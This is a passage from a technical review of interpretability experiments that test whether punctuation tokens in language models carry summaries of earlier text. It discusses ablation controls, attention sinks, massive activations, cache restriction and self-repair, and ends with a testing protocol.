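These controls matter because a period could carry "purple" without carrying any information about who is purple. Chauhan and colleagues could then still get "True" in their example, even though the period held much less than a summary of the sentence. Another useful test would be to swap in the activation from the period after "Ben is not purple". An answer of "False" would be strong evidence that the swap transferred content, because the unaltered model should answer "Unknown" and the activation from the positive sentence should produce "True".

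The researcher can also keep the swap and change the question. *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse* (2026) altered a fact in the input of tool-using models and compared cases that depended on that fact with cases that didn't. It found no effect in the cases that didn't, but notes that this doesn't show the effect is zero in general. In the Ben example, the corresponding control is to ask "Is Fiona grey?" after the swap. The answer should still be "True", since the second sentence hasn't changed.

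Swapping the question mark's activation in the last layer would check the setup, because if the answer is read out at that position, the swap must reproduce the answer from the override run. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses this kind of swap as a reference, because replacing the whole state at the read-out gives the network's own accuracy on the inputs that supplied the new states. A much lower score would point to an error in the code or a different read-out position.

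Finally, the margin of error must account for related prompts. *RouteVerify* has 290 pairs from 235 groups of related problems, and calculates uncertainty by resampling whole groups rather than individual pairs. RuleTaker pairs should also be resampled in groups, because many questions can share one passage. Chauhan and colleagues report neither the number of pairs nor a margin of error. With 100 independent pairs, an IIA of 60% would have a margin of about 10 percentage points, so DeepSeek's rise from 20% to 60% would be too large to be sampling error. If those 100 pairs came from ten passages, the margin could be roughly three times as wide.

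## Other ways of measuring what punctuation carries

Zeroing or swapping a period's activation changes the whole vector, so neither method shows which part of it mattered. Other researchers have removed a single property from punctuation tokens, reconstructed earlier text from them, deleted them from the prompt, or prevented later tokens from attending to most of the words around them. Most of these experiments use larger models than GPT-2 small and don't fine-tune them on the task, so their results are less likely than the RuleTaker results to be caused by fine-tuning. Some test whether information can be decoded from the punctuation tokens, some whether the model uses it, and some whether it is sufficient.

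### Removing sentiment from commas

A comma has no sentiment of its own, so if the activation at the comma in "Beautifully acted, with a clever ending" records that the review is positive so far, the model must have moved that information there from the earlier words. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) tested whether Pythia-2.8b relies on such information when it classifies movie reviews.

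They first looked for a direction $d$ in the residual stream that separates positive from negative text. They used template reviews with adjectives such as "incredible" and "horrible" and a method called distributed alignment search. This method adjusts $d$ so that swapping only the component along $d$ between a positive and a negative prompt changes the answer as much as possible. Simpler methods, such as sorting the activations into two clusters, gave similar directions. To remove sentiment from an activation, they replaced its component along $d$ with the dataset average, whereas amnesic probing would have subtracted the component. The rest of the vector is unchanged, including whatever identifies the token as a comma.

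For the test, they took one-sentence reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, added "Review Sentiment:", and compared the model's probabilities for "positive" and "negative". They required these completions to be among the model's ten most likely next tokens, and kept only reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia classified correctly. Accuracy without intervention is therefore 100%, and guessing would give about 50%.

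| What they removed | Where | Accuracy | Above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random direction | all tokens | over 99% | under 2% |
| The sentiment direction | all tokens | 62% | 76% |
| The sentiment direction | commas only | 82% | 36% |
| Everything except the average comma | commas only | 81% | 38% |

The last column shows each drop as a share of the 50 points that accuracy can lose before it reaches chance. Removing sentiment at all tokens lowers accuracy by 38 points, or 76% of that range, and removing it only at commas lowers accuracy by 18 points, or 36%. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports both shares. The drop from commas alone is 47% (18/38) of the drop from all tokens, which is a lot for tokens that have no sentiment of their own.

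This experiment tests whether the model uses the information at commas, and it avoids two weaknesses of zeroing. An average comma still marks a boundary, so losing the boundary can't explain the drop. The intervention also covers every layer, so later layers can't restore what the researchers removed. In the last two rows, replacing the whole vector does hardly more damage than replacing one direction in it, so sentiment seems to be nearly all that the commas contribute to this task.

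The test doesn't show that commas are sufficient, because Tigges and colleagues never kept the sentiment at commas while removing it elsewhere. It doesn't show that commas are special either, because none of the four ablations removes sentiment from an equal number of ordinary words, such as "and" or "film", where it might also collect. The percentages also depend on the baseline. If 55% of the selected reviews were positive, the two shares would rise to 84% and 40%.

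Sentiment is also unusually easy to summarise, because a comma can record "positive so far" as a single number along one direction. To answer whether Harry is round, a period would have to record who is tall, or which property implies which, including how those parts relate. The comma result makes it more plausible that periods could do this but doesn't test it.

### Swapping what attention heads read

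Tigges and colleagues also used short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the story ends with "Jack feels very". The model should score "excited" higher than "nervous" if Jack loves parties, and lower if he hates them. They measured the logit difference, which is the gap between the scores of the two kinds of completion.

The researchers replaced value vectors with those from a story with the opposite preferences, either at the words before the comma or at the commas and periods. They kept the attention weights from the original run, so each head weighted every position as before and only the content changed. Otherwise, the model could have attended less to the altered tokens.

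The table shows how far the logit difference fell in each of seven models. A drop of more than 100% means the opposite answer ended up with the higher logit.

| Model | All values | Words before the comma | Commas and periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | 75% | 38% | 37% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 152% | 46% | 68% |
| Mistral-7b | 155% | 16% | 100% |
| Gemma-2b | 152% | 68% | 42% |
| Gemma-7b | 120% | 42% | 52% |
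| Qwen-1.8b | 181% | 71% | 72% |
| Qwen-7b | 145% | 32% | 36% |

In Pythia-2.8b, the two partial effects add up to the full effect, so half of it passes through the punctuation. In the other six models they don't add up to it, and in Qwen-7b their sum is less than half of it. Words after the comma in the stories, such as "and joins them whenever possible", also express the preference. The swap at the words leaves these out, but the period after them can summarise them. The comparison may therefore favour punctuation somewhat, although Mistral's 100% against 16% is a large gap to explain this way.

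Gemma-2b is the first-generation model, one of the two that Chauhan and colleagues may have tested. They found punctuation necessary in none of the layers they report, and swapping the first period had almost no effect. In this experiment, Gemma-2b loses 42% of its logit difference, but the task is different and the intervention changes the values at several punctuation marks in all layers at once. A model that reads a little from each mark in many layers could show a large effect here and almost none in a test of one period in one layer. We therefore can't conclude from the RuleTaker results that Gemma does not use punctuation.

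Periods also mattered more relative to words as distance increased. When Tigges and colleagues put irrelevant text after each preference, the ratio of the periods' effect to the words' effect rose from 0.29 with no added tokens to 0.63 with 10, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. A model might rely more on a summary when the original words are far away. But their example of irrelevant text contains periods. If the swap included those, the ratio could have risen partly because the researchers were changing more tokens. RuleTaker allows a test of distance without added text, because the number of sentences between a fact and the question already varies. If distance matters, zeroing a period should do more damage when its sentence comes early in a long passage.

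In GPT-2 small, the main summary was at a noun, the second "movie" in prompts of the form "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Two heads in layer 7 collected sentiment from "incredible" and "enjoyed" at that noun, and heads in layers 8 and 9 carried it to the last token. Other heads read the two sentiment words directly. The model relied mainly on the noun even though the prompt contained a comma, a period and a colon. Since this model was not fine-tuned, fine-tuning on RuleTaker may have taught GPT-2 to rely on periods, although the different task could also explain the difference.

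### Reconstructing the earlier text from one token

A probe normally tests for one property that the researcher has chosen in advance. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, instead measured how well a trained decoder can reconstruct all the text before a token from that token's activations alone. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the language model on a passage and collect the activations at one token from every layer.
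2. Combine them with learned weights and pass the result through a small network, which gives a single vector $e_i$.
3. Give this vector to a trainable copy of the same language model, which tries to write out the preceding text.
4. Train the added parts and the copy on random fragments from collections of short stories, textbooks and similar material.

The score for token $i$ is

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i),$$

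where $w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}$ are the tokens before it. At the first period of the Harry prompt, the decoder would have to produce "Harry is tall". If it gave this text a probability of 50%, the score would be 0.69, and at 1% it would be 4.6. A lower score means a better reconstruction.

On fragments of Wikipedia articles, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the lowest average scores and nouns had the highest in all the models tested, from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. A noun at the end of a sentence has access to almost all the text that the following period has, so differences in access can't explain this. The earlier text must be either more fully present at the period or easier for this decoder to extract there.

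The high rank of determiners counts against the idea that a token is easy to decode because it closes a unit of text, since "the" usually opens a phrase. A simpler explanation is that each activation also has to help predict the next token. Almost any noun could follow "the", so predicting the right one may take information from the whole passage, whereas grammar often limits what follows a noun to a few short words. A period is like "the" in this respect, because a new sentence can begin in many ways. If this explanation is right, the information is at the period to help predict the next token, and later tokens may never read it.

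The experiment therefore tests whether information can be decoded from a token, but cannot show whether the model uses it. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models may use these tokens as "aggregators of memory", but the reconstruction does not test this because it leaves the model and its answer unchanged. The experiment also combines the activations from all layers, so it cannot show which layers contain the information. A period could score well because of layers 2 and 3, for example, even if it contained much less information by layer 8.

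The decoder brings knowledge of its own as well. It starts as a copy of a language model, so it can guess plausible text without learning much from $e_i$. One remedy is to train a second decoder that receives no activation and to report the gain:

$$G_i = \log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i) - \log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

If "Harry is tall" had a probability of 50% with the activation and 40% without it, the activation would have added very little. Longer texts are also harder to reconstruct in full, so a fair comparison between nouns and punctuation would use texts of equal length. Razzhigaev and colleagues caution that the decoder's design and training data may influence the scores.

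They also fitted the single linear map that best turns each layer's activations into the next layer's, and measured how far each token departed from it. Tokens with better reconstructions tended to depart less, which would fit with punctuation carrying its information forward with little further processing. But the correlation ranged from 0.56 in Gemma-2-9b to 0.05 in Llama-3 8B, where it explains almost none of the variation between tokens.

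### Deleting punctuation from the prompt

The simplest experiment is to edit the text instead of the activations. Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted all punctuation from two benchmarks, MMLU and BABILong-4k. In a separate test, they deleted all stop words, which are common function words such as "the" and "and". MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions. BABILong-4k scatters a few relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of text from books.

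| Model | MMLU, original | No punctuation | No stop words | BABILong, original | No punctuation | No stop words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8% | 39.1% | 34.7% | 42.0% | 37.7% | 33.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 41.1% | 35.9% | 37.3% | 32.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0% | 41.9% | 36.5% | 38.8% | 35.9% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2% | 34.8% | 33.2% | 36.6% | 33.3% | 32.6% |

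Deleting punctuation had little effect on MMLU. Llama-3.2-3B scores 14.8 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and it loses only 0.7 points without punctuation, compared with 5.1 without stop words. On BABILong, deleting punctuation lowers scores by 2.9 to 5.1 points. Deleting stop words lowers them more in three of the four models, and by nearly the same amount in Mistral. Stop words make up much more of ordinary text than punctuation does, so these figures don't show which kind of token matters more per deletion.

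Deleting tokens changes what the text says before the model has stored anything, so the drops are not clear support for Razzhigaev and colleagues' view that models store contextual signals in such tokens. Without punctuation, the Harry prompt reads "Harry is tall Tall people are round Is Harry round". The model has to work out where each sentence ends, and every later word moves to an earlier position. Deleting stop words can do more damage. "If Dave is nice then he is happy" might shrink to "Dave nice happy", which no longer states a rule. Human readers would also make more mistakes on such texts, but that would not show that their memory was located at the missing words.

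A small drop in accuracy is just as hard to interpret. If the model normally stores a sentence's content at the period, it may store that content at the last word when there is no period. Accuracy would then hardly change, even though the period's activation was necessary in the original prompt. Deletion tests whether the written mark helps, so it can't replace a necessity test on activations. Zeroing or averaging the activation in a middle layer leaves the text intact and lets the earlier layers use the mark as a boundary.

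The researchers also asked GPT-4o to delete only the stop words and punctuation that could be removed without changing the meaning. Accuracy still fell in all eight comparisons. On BABILong, however, Mistral scored 31.2% and Qwen 30.8% after this selective deletion, lower than the 31.4% and 32.2% they scored when a simple rule deleted every stop word and punctuation mark. The selective deletion shouldn't have lowered accuracy more. GPT-4o may have dropped or altered other words while copying thousands of tokens, or the differences may be within the margin of error, which the table doesn't give.

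### Keeping mainly separators in the cache

While a transformer generates text, the software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, and engineers would like to discard most of it. If punctuation summarises the words before it, a model should be able to work with only the punctuation's keys and values in the cache.

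Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *SepLLM*, built a method on this idea after noticing that Llama-3-8B-Instruct attends heavily to commas, periods and newlines. Restricting the cache tests whether these tokens also supply useful content. In their design, the token at position $i$ can attend only to

$$V_i = \{1, \dots, a\} \;\cup\; \{j < i : j \text{ is a separator}\} \;\cup\; \{j : i - n \le j \le i\},$$

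that is, to the first $a$ tokens, all earlier separators, and roughly the $n$ most recent tokens. The restriction applies while the model reads the prompt as well as while it generates. Tokens outside the set take no share of the attention, so the design avoids the problem that zeroed tokens still compete for it.

Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, without further training, on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the prompt) and MMLU questions. They compared the full cache and SepLLM with StreamingLLM, an earlier method that keeps only the first and the most recent tokens, and with a variant that keeps evenly spaced tokens instead of separators.

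| Tokens kept | Share of cache used on GSM8K | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| First 3, separators, last 256 | 47% | 77.2% | 64.7% |
| First 3, last 256 | 26% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| First 3, last 380 | 48% | 70.9% | 63.4% |
| First 3, every fourth token, last 256 | 49% | 72.7% | 62.9% |

A second table in the paper gives slightly different GSM8K scores for the two StreamingLLM settings, 68.8% and 71.4%, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

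The row with every fourth token is the control that the GPT-2 experiments lack. It uses about as much of the cache as SepLLM but scores 4.5 points lower on GSM8K and 1.8 points lower on MMLU, so it matters which tokens remain. Adding separators to the first 3 and last 256 tokens recovers 7.5 of the 8.1 points that StreamingLLM loses on GSM8K (92%) and 2.6 of the 3.6 points it loses on MMLU (71%).

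This is evidence about sufficiency, but the sufficient set includes much more than the separators. In the GSM8K runs, 259 tokens make up about 26% of the cache, so the average context is around 1,000 tokens, most of it worked examples. The current problem and the solution so far usually fit in the last 256 tokens, so the model can read the numbers it needs directly from the words. The separators have to supply only what the model takes from the examples, such as the format of a solution. The test would show nothing on the Harry prompt, because a 256-token window would cover the whole passage.

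Information from older words can also reach the answer through a chain of recent tokens. It can move forward by about 256 positions in each layer, so over Llama's 32 layers it could travel more than 8,000 positions. StreamingLLM has the same chain but scores much lower, so comparing the two methods gives better evidence about separators than SepLLM's score alone.

The default set has nine types of separator. With four types, GSM8K accuracy was 76.7%, using 38% of the cache. With two, accuracy fell to 70.7% while cache use fell by only another 1.5 percentage points, so a small number of tokens made a large difference. Adding the omitted types back one at a time would show whether one of them was responsible, and whether it summarised the preceding text or helped the model keep the worked examples apart.

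The first few tokens were necessary too. On WikiText passages of 20,000 tokens, dropping four initial tokens but keeping the separators raised SepLLM's perplexity from 8.8 to 12.5. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

A more direct test of storage hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long text and asks about it at the end. SepLLM retrieved the needle in most cases, while StreamingLLM could not do the task. Chen and colleagues take this as proof that separators hold compressed segments, because SepLLM discards the needle's own keys and values. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, they left full attention in the first two and last two layers, where later tokens could still attend to the needle's words. The separators in the middle layers may have helped the model locate the needle, and the last layers may then have copied the answer from the original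 words. Restricting attention in those four layers as well would test whether the separators store the answer or only help the model find it.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model with 160 million parameters from scratch under the restriction. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, it scored 29.0% with a window of 64 tokens, compared with 26.7% for the same window without separators. With a window of 128 it scored 33.2%, compared with 33.3% for a model with full attention. Training can evidently teach a small model to route information through separators when other routes are closed, but this doesn't show that an ordinary model, with every route open, does the same.

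### Using punctuation to find the right block

Punctuation could also help a model locate information that remains in the words. A period would then matter more for its key, which determines whether an attention head reads from it, than for its value. *Punctuation-aware Hybrid Trainable Sparse Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses punctuation this way.

Their method divides the context into blocks of 16 tokens. For each block $B$, it computes the average key of all tokens, $M_0(B)$, and the average key of the punctuation tokens, $M_p(B)$, and combines them:

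$$M(B) = \lambda\, M_0(B) + (1 - \lambda)\, M_p(B), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

If the block has no punctuation, $M_p(B)$ equals $M_0(B)$. The model compares its current query with $M(B)$ for every block, selects the $K$ blocks that match best, and attends to all the tokens in them. Because the model can read the words in these blocks directly, its success doesn't show whether the punctuation holds their content.

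With a 4,000-token context, the method always keeps the first 16 tokens and a local window of 128, regardless of punctuation. The needle scores below are for Qwen3-0.6B-Base without further training. They compare the method with InfLLM v2, which is similar but doesn't treat punctuation separately.

| Blocks selected | With punctuation keys | InfLLM v2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5 | 80.6 |
| 2 | 96.4 | 94.0 |
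| 4 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| 8 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| 16 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

Punctuation helps by about three points when the model can select only one block, and the advantage disappears as it selects more. After further training with full attention, the punctuation method led by 3.4 points with one block but trailed by 1.2 with two. When both methods used two blocks in training and inference, it led by 5.4 points, 95.0 to 89.6. The benefit is therefore clearest when the model can learn to put useful information into the punctuation keys.

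For contexts of 32,000 tokens, Qiu and colleagues report a 10.8% reduction in information loss with 97.3% of the tokens ignored. The remaining 2.7% is nearly 900 tokens, including 640 in the initial block and the local window, which the method always keeps. Punctuation influences only the choice of the other 250 or so. A researcher could test whether punctuation is especially useful for this choice by replacing $M_p(B)$ with the average key of the block's nouns, or with the key of its last token, and comparing the scores.

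## Telling stored content from damage, attention sinks and self-repair

Many language models use a special marker at the start of every input. The marker is the same for every text and has no earlier tokens to read from, so it can't store anything about the passage. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with this marker always in first position, then ran it without the marker. Its loss on new text rose from 2.69 to 7.56, a rise in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. The marker is therefore necessary for this model even though it holds no information about the text.

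Periods could be necessary for a similar reason. Conversely, ablations can make a token that the model relies on look unimportant.

| Source of error | Effect on the necessity test | Effect on the sufficiency test | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost attention sink | a token without content looks necessary | tokens with enough content look insufficient | keep the first token |
| Values the model never met in training | a token without content looks necessary | tokens with enough content look insufficient | insert typical values instead of zeros |
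| Self-repair | a token that the model uses looks unnecessary | a token that the model normally ignores can look sufficient | ablate the possible backups too |
| Lost computation | a token without content looks necessary | tokens with enough content look insufficient | swap in the same kind of token from another prompt |

### How attention sinks work

An attention head's weights must sum to one, so it always attends to something. When no token is useful, the head can put most of its weight on an attention sink, a token whose value vector is so small that it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that focuses sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. The marker has the smallest value vector, so by default the head changes the residual stream very little.

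Suppose a head at the question mark of the Harry prompt gives the first token a score of 4 and each of the other twelve a score of −1. The first token receives 92.5% of the attention and the others share 7.5%. If a researcher zeroes the first token in a model without biases, that token's score drops to 0 and the others' share rises to 82%. The head now adds about eleven times as much of their content.

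Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep a model from blending its tokens' vectors too much over many layers. In Gemma 7B, changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", affected other tokens' activations much more when the start marker was missing. Zeroing a sink can therefore damage information at other positions, even though the sink stores none.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested whether a sink needs any content. They trained small models in which every head had one extra learned key, paired with a value of zero. This key became a sink in 73% of the heads, and the first token was no longer a sink in any head. The loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 for an ordinary model, so the sink could function without supplying any content.

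Language models can be trained to work without sinks. When Gu and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters using a form of attention whose weights need not sum to one, sinks almost disappeared and the loss was only slightly higher, 3.10 instead of 3.07. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, also conclude that developers can suppress sinks without making a model worse. But ablations test models that have already finished training, and a model that has learned to rely on a sink can fail when a researcher removes it.

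### Massive activations at periods

Sinks are not always at the first token. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) applies the term to any token that absorbs a disproportionate share of attention. In many models these tokens have massive activations, which are single entries of the vector with enormous values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count an entry as massive if it exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 times the median or more. Its location depends on the model:

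| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | GPT-2, LLaMA2-13B, MPT |
| First token and first period or newline | LLaMA2-7B |
| First token, punctuation and some words such as "and" or "of" | Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Phi-2, LLaMA2-70B, Falcon-40B |

In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing all the periods in a passage would also zero a probable attention sink, so a drop in accuracy would be weak evidence that periods summarise their sentences.

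A period with massive activations is also a poor place to store a summary. In one LLaMA2-7B example, the four largest entries were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. Even the two smaller values alone would give a 4,096-entry vector a root mean square of about 15. Normalisation divides by this number before the next attention step, which reduces an entry of 0.5 to about 0.03. In a vector with a root mean square of 0.5, the same entry would become 1, so any information about the sentence would be about thirty times weaker at such a period. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models put these large constants at punctuation because little meaning is lost there, which is nearly the opposite of the summary hypothesis.

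In GPT-2, however, a sink probably doesn't explain why periods were necessary in layers 0 to 4, because the model's massive activations appear only at the first token. In other models the sink can move. *House of Cards* (2024) found Mistral-7B's massive activations at the first period when the input had no start marker, and at the marker when it had one. Adding a start marker before testing may therefore keep the first period from acting as a sink.

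### Zeros, averages and values from other prompts

Zeroing can also do damage simply because the resulting vector is unlike any the later layers received in training. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of 141, so zero is 18 standard deviations below the mean.

Two alternatives give the later layers something more familiar. Mean ablation replaces the activation with an average over $N$ prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the activation from another prompt $x'$ chosen at random:

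$$\tilde h_{\text{zero}} = 0, \qquad \tilde h_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h(x_n), \qquad \tilde h_{\text{resample}} = h(x').$$

Setting activations to zero can lead to the opposite conclusion from setting them to their averages. When Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing four activations of median size did no harm. When they instead set the four massive activations to their averages, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. The model needed these activations to be present, but they carried no information about the particular text.

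*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated this comparison in many more models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of them.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
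| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Zeroing changed perplexity by less than 1% in GPT-2, but the same intervention can ruin another model. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would collapse, so a researcher has to test each one.

A small example shows how the three methods can disagree. Suppose that 60% of prompts describe a tall person and 40% a short one, and the question is whether the person is tall. The activation at the period has two entries, a constant $c = 10$ and a fact $f$, which is 1 for tall and −1 for short. The word "tall" or "short" has its own copy of the fact, $w$. The model answers "True" if a score $D$ is above zero and "False" otherwise. Three models compute $D$ differently:

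- Model A reads the fact from the period: $D = (c - 10) + f$.
- Model B reads the fact from the word and only the constant from the period: $D = (c - 10) + w$.
- Model C reads the fact from the word, but also needs $f$ to have its usual size: $D = 2(f^2 - 1) + w$.

All three are always right when intact. Ablating the period gives these accuracies:

| Replacement at the period | Model A | Model B | Model C |
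|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Mean ($c = 10$, $f = 0.2$) | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| Resample | 52% | 100% | 100% |

Zeroing makes every model answer "False", so it can't show which one gets the fact from the period. Substituting the mean rules out model B but not model C, because the average of 1 and −1 is a value that no real prompt produces. Only resampling identifies model A as the one that gets the fact from the period. However, resampling often inserts the opposite fact instead of just removing the original, and a model that would have managed without the fact may follow the false one.

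The average also has to come from comparable tokens. Owen and colleagues computed separate averages for the first token and for later ones. For periods in LLaMA2-7B, a researcher would need one average for the first and another for the rest. If one period in ten has an entry of 800 and the others have entries near zero, the overall average is about 80, which is wrong for all of them.

### The first token in the sufficiency test

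A test that keeps only the punctuation tokens must zero all the others, including the first token. If the model uses the first token as an attention sink, accuracy can collapse even when the punctuation tokens hold all the information needed to answer.

A missing attention sink could explain part of the difference between GPT-2 and Gemma in the RuleTaker experiments. Keeping only the periods and question mark worked in GPT-2 from layer 7 on, but in Gemma only in layers 12, 15 and 17. Removing massive activations also hardly affects GPT-2, while it raises Gemma-2-2B's perplexity to about twelve times its normal value. If a missing sink is the problem, the test should be more likely to pass late in the network, where few attention steps remain to go wrong. Gemma's results roughly fit this.

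The evidence is indirect, however, because Owen and colleagues changed a few entries and measured perplexity, whereas Chauhan and colleagues erased whole vectors and measured answers. Chauhan and colleagues also don't report whether their Gemma prompts began with a start marker. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B without one.

The zeroed words may replace part of the lost sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues observed that many ordinary attention scores are negative once massive activations have appeared. In models without biases, a zeroed token has a score of zero, so it can absorb spare attention without adding anything to the output. Unlike a real sink, it also absorbs attention in heads that would otherwise use it to read information from other tokens.

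DeepSeek's odd result, in which punctuation is sufficient in the first layer and then not again until the end, might have a related cause. If the researcher zeroes the first token before the attention sink forms, the first period could become the sink instead. A few layers later, it may be too late for the sink to move. Owen and colleagues found that a Llama-style model run without a start marker divided its attention between the first token and the period. Nobody has tested this explanation in DeepSeek, but a researcher could easily do so by repeating the experiment with the first token's activation kept.

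The researcher can keep a start marker because it contains no information about the passage. If the prompt starts with an ordinary word such as "Harry", the researcher can replace that token's activation with the average activation of first tokens in other prompts. This should preserve much of the attention sink without revealing the name.

### Self-repair

Self-repair makes tokens look less important than they are, whereas the errors described so far make them look more important. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reported that when one attention layer of a language model was removed, another layer compensated. A model can recover by refilling a zeroed position, or through changes in components at other positions, which may take over a role they don't normally have.

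Even normalisation can produce some of this effect. Suppose that the vector at the read-out position contains 3 units of evidence for "True" from the periods, 3 units from the words, and 4 units of unrelated information at right angles to both. Normalisation divides by the vector's length, apart from a constant factor. The evidence then counts for

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{6^2 + 4^2}} = 0.83 \quad \text{before the ablation and} \quad \frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2}} = 0.60 \quad \text{after it.}$$

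The periods supplied half of the evidence, but removing their contribution lowers the normalised score by only 28%. The model's answer may not change, so accuracy would show no effect. Recording the difference between the logits of the right answer and the runner-up would reveal the drop.

Chauhan and colleagues added the sufficiency test because of self-repair. The test helps when the chosen tokens hold everything the model needs, because it detects that information even if the word tokens hold another copy.

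A sufficiency test doesn't help when boundary tokens hold only part of the information required for the answer. Suppose the intact model reads a rule from a period and a fact from a word, but other words can supply the rule if the period fails. Zeroing the period does no harm because the other words still supply the rule. Keeping only the period fails because the fact is missing. The period therefore looks irrelevant in both tests, although the intact model reads it on every prompt.

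A positive result is ambiguous too, because zeroing the words may cause later layers to use a copy of the information at the period, which they would not otherwise use. In the Gemma layers where punctuation was sufficient but not necessary, the intact model could be using the punctuation, with the words as a backup, or the reverse.

To look for backups, a researcher can ablate the periods together with another candidate, such as the last word of each sentence. If neither ablation hurts performance alone but both together do, one can stand in for the other. To limit self-repair, the researcher can also hold the later attention weights at their values from the intact run, as Tigges and colleagues did, although the MLPs can still adjust.

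### Extra computation without stored text

Every extra token gives the model another position for computation in every layer. Chauhan and colleagues cite Pfau and colleagues (2024), *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, for the idea that punctuation can provide extra computation steps regardless of its linguistic function. Tokens that do this are called filler tokens. Removing periods might therefore lower a model's accuracy by leaving it fewer positions for computation, even if no later token was using sentence information stored at the periods.

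Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, put long strings of characters such as slashes between the system prompt and a maths question. Scores rose in all six models and on both tests.

| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| DS-Math-7B-instruct | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 3.1 | 2.0 |
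| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| DS-R1-Qwen-7B | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.2 | 2.3 |

The slashes come before the question, so the causal mask prevents them from storing any of it. The individual gains are weak evidence. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and with five runs each, even the largest gain of 5.2 points is only about eight more correct answers out of 150. The effect also varied with the length, type and position of the inserted text, so the published settings may be among the favourable ones. Still, all twelve comparisons showed gains, which would be unusual if the tokens did nothing.

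Shi and colleagues don't attribute the gains to extra thinking steps. In their account, the slashes take a little attention away from the real tokens and add nearly the same vector everywhere, so a head's update becomes

$$\text{update}_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\text{update}_{\text{old}} + \sigma,$$

where $\lambda$ is slightly below 1 and $\sigma$ is roughly constant. This shifts the values inside the first layer's MLP away from zero. They report that changing those values directly, without adding any tokens, gives similar gains. The zeroed words in a sufficiency test on GPT-2, which also add the same vector everywhere, may change accuracy in a similar way.

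Swapping in a period from another prompt helps distinguish stored content from damage, because the replacement has the same position and function as the original. If accuracy stays high, the original period's content didn't matter. Swaps also rule out attention sinks. Tigges and colleagues found a large effect when they swapped punctuation between two stories in Mistral-7B. A constant stored for use as a sink would be much the same in both stories, so it couldn't have caused that effect.

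A swap still doesn't show whether a period stores the text before it or the result of a computation on that text. Suppose the prompt is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round." and the new activation at the second period comes from "Harry is kind. Kind people are round." The answer to "Is Harry kind?" should stay "Unknown" if the period carries only the conclusion that Harry is round, but it may change to "True" if the period carries the text.

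### A protocol for testing boundary tokens

The exclusions come first because they determine which tokens are available for the controls.

| Step | What the researcher does | Did Chauhan and colleagues do it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exclude the read-out token | leave it out of the tested set and report it separately | in part: separate results for periods and question mark, GPT-2 only |
| 2. Keep the first token | preserve its activation, or its average, in every run | not reported |
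| 3. Random sets of equal size | ablate or keep as many randomly chosen tokens as there are boundary tokens | not reported |
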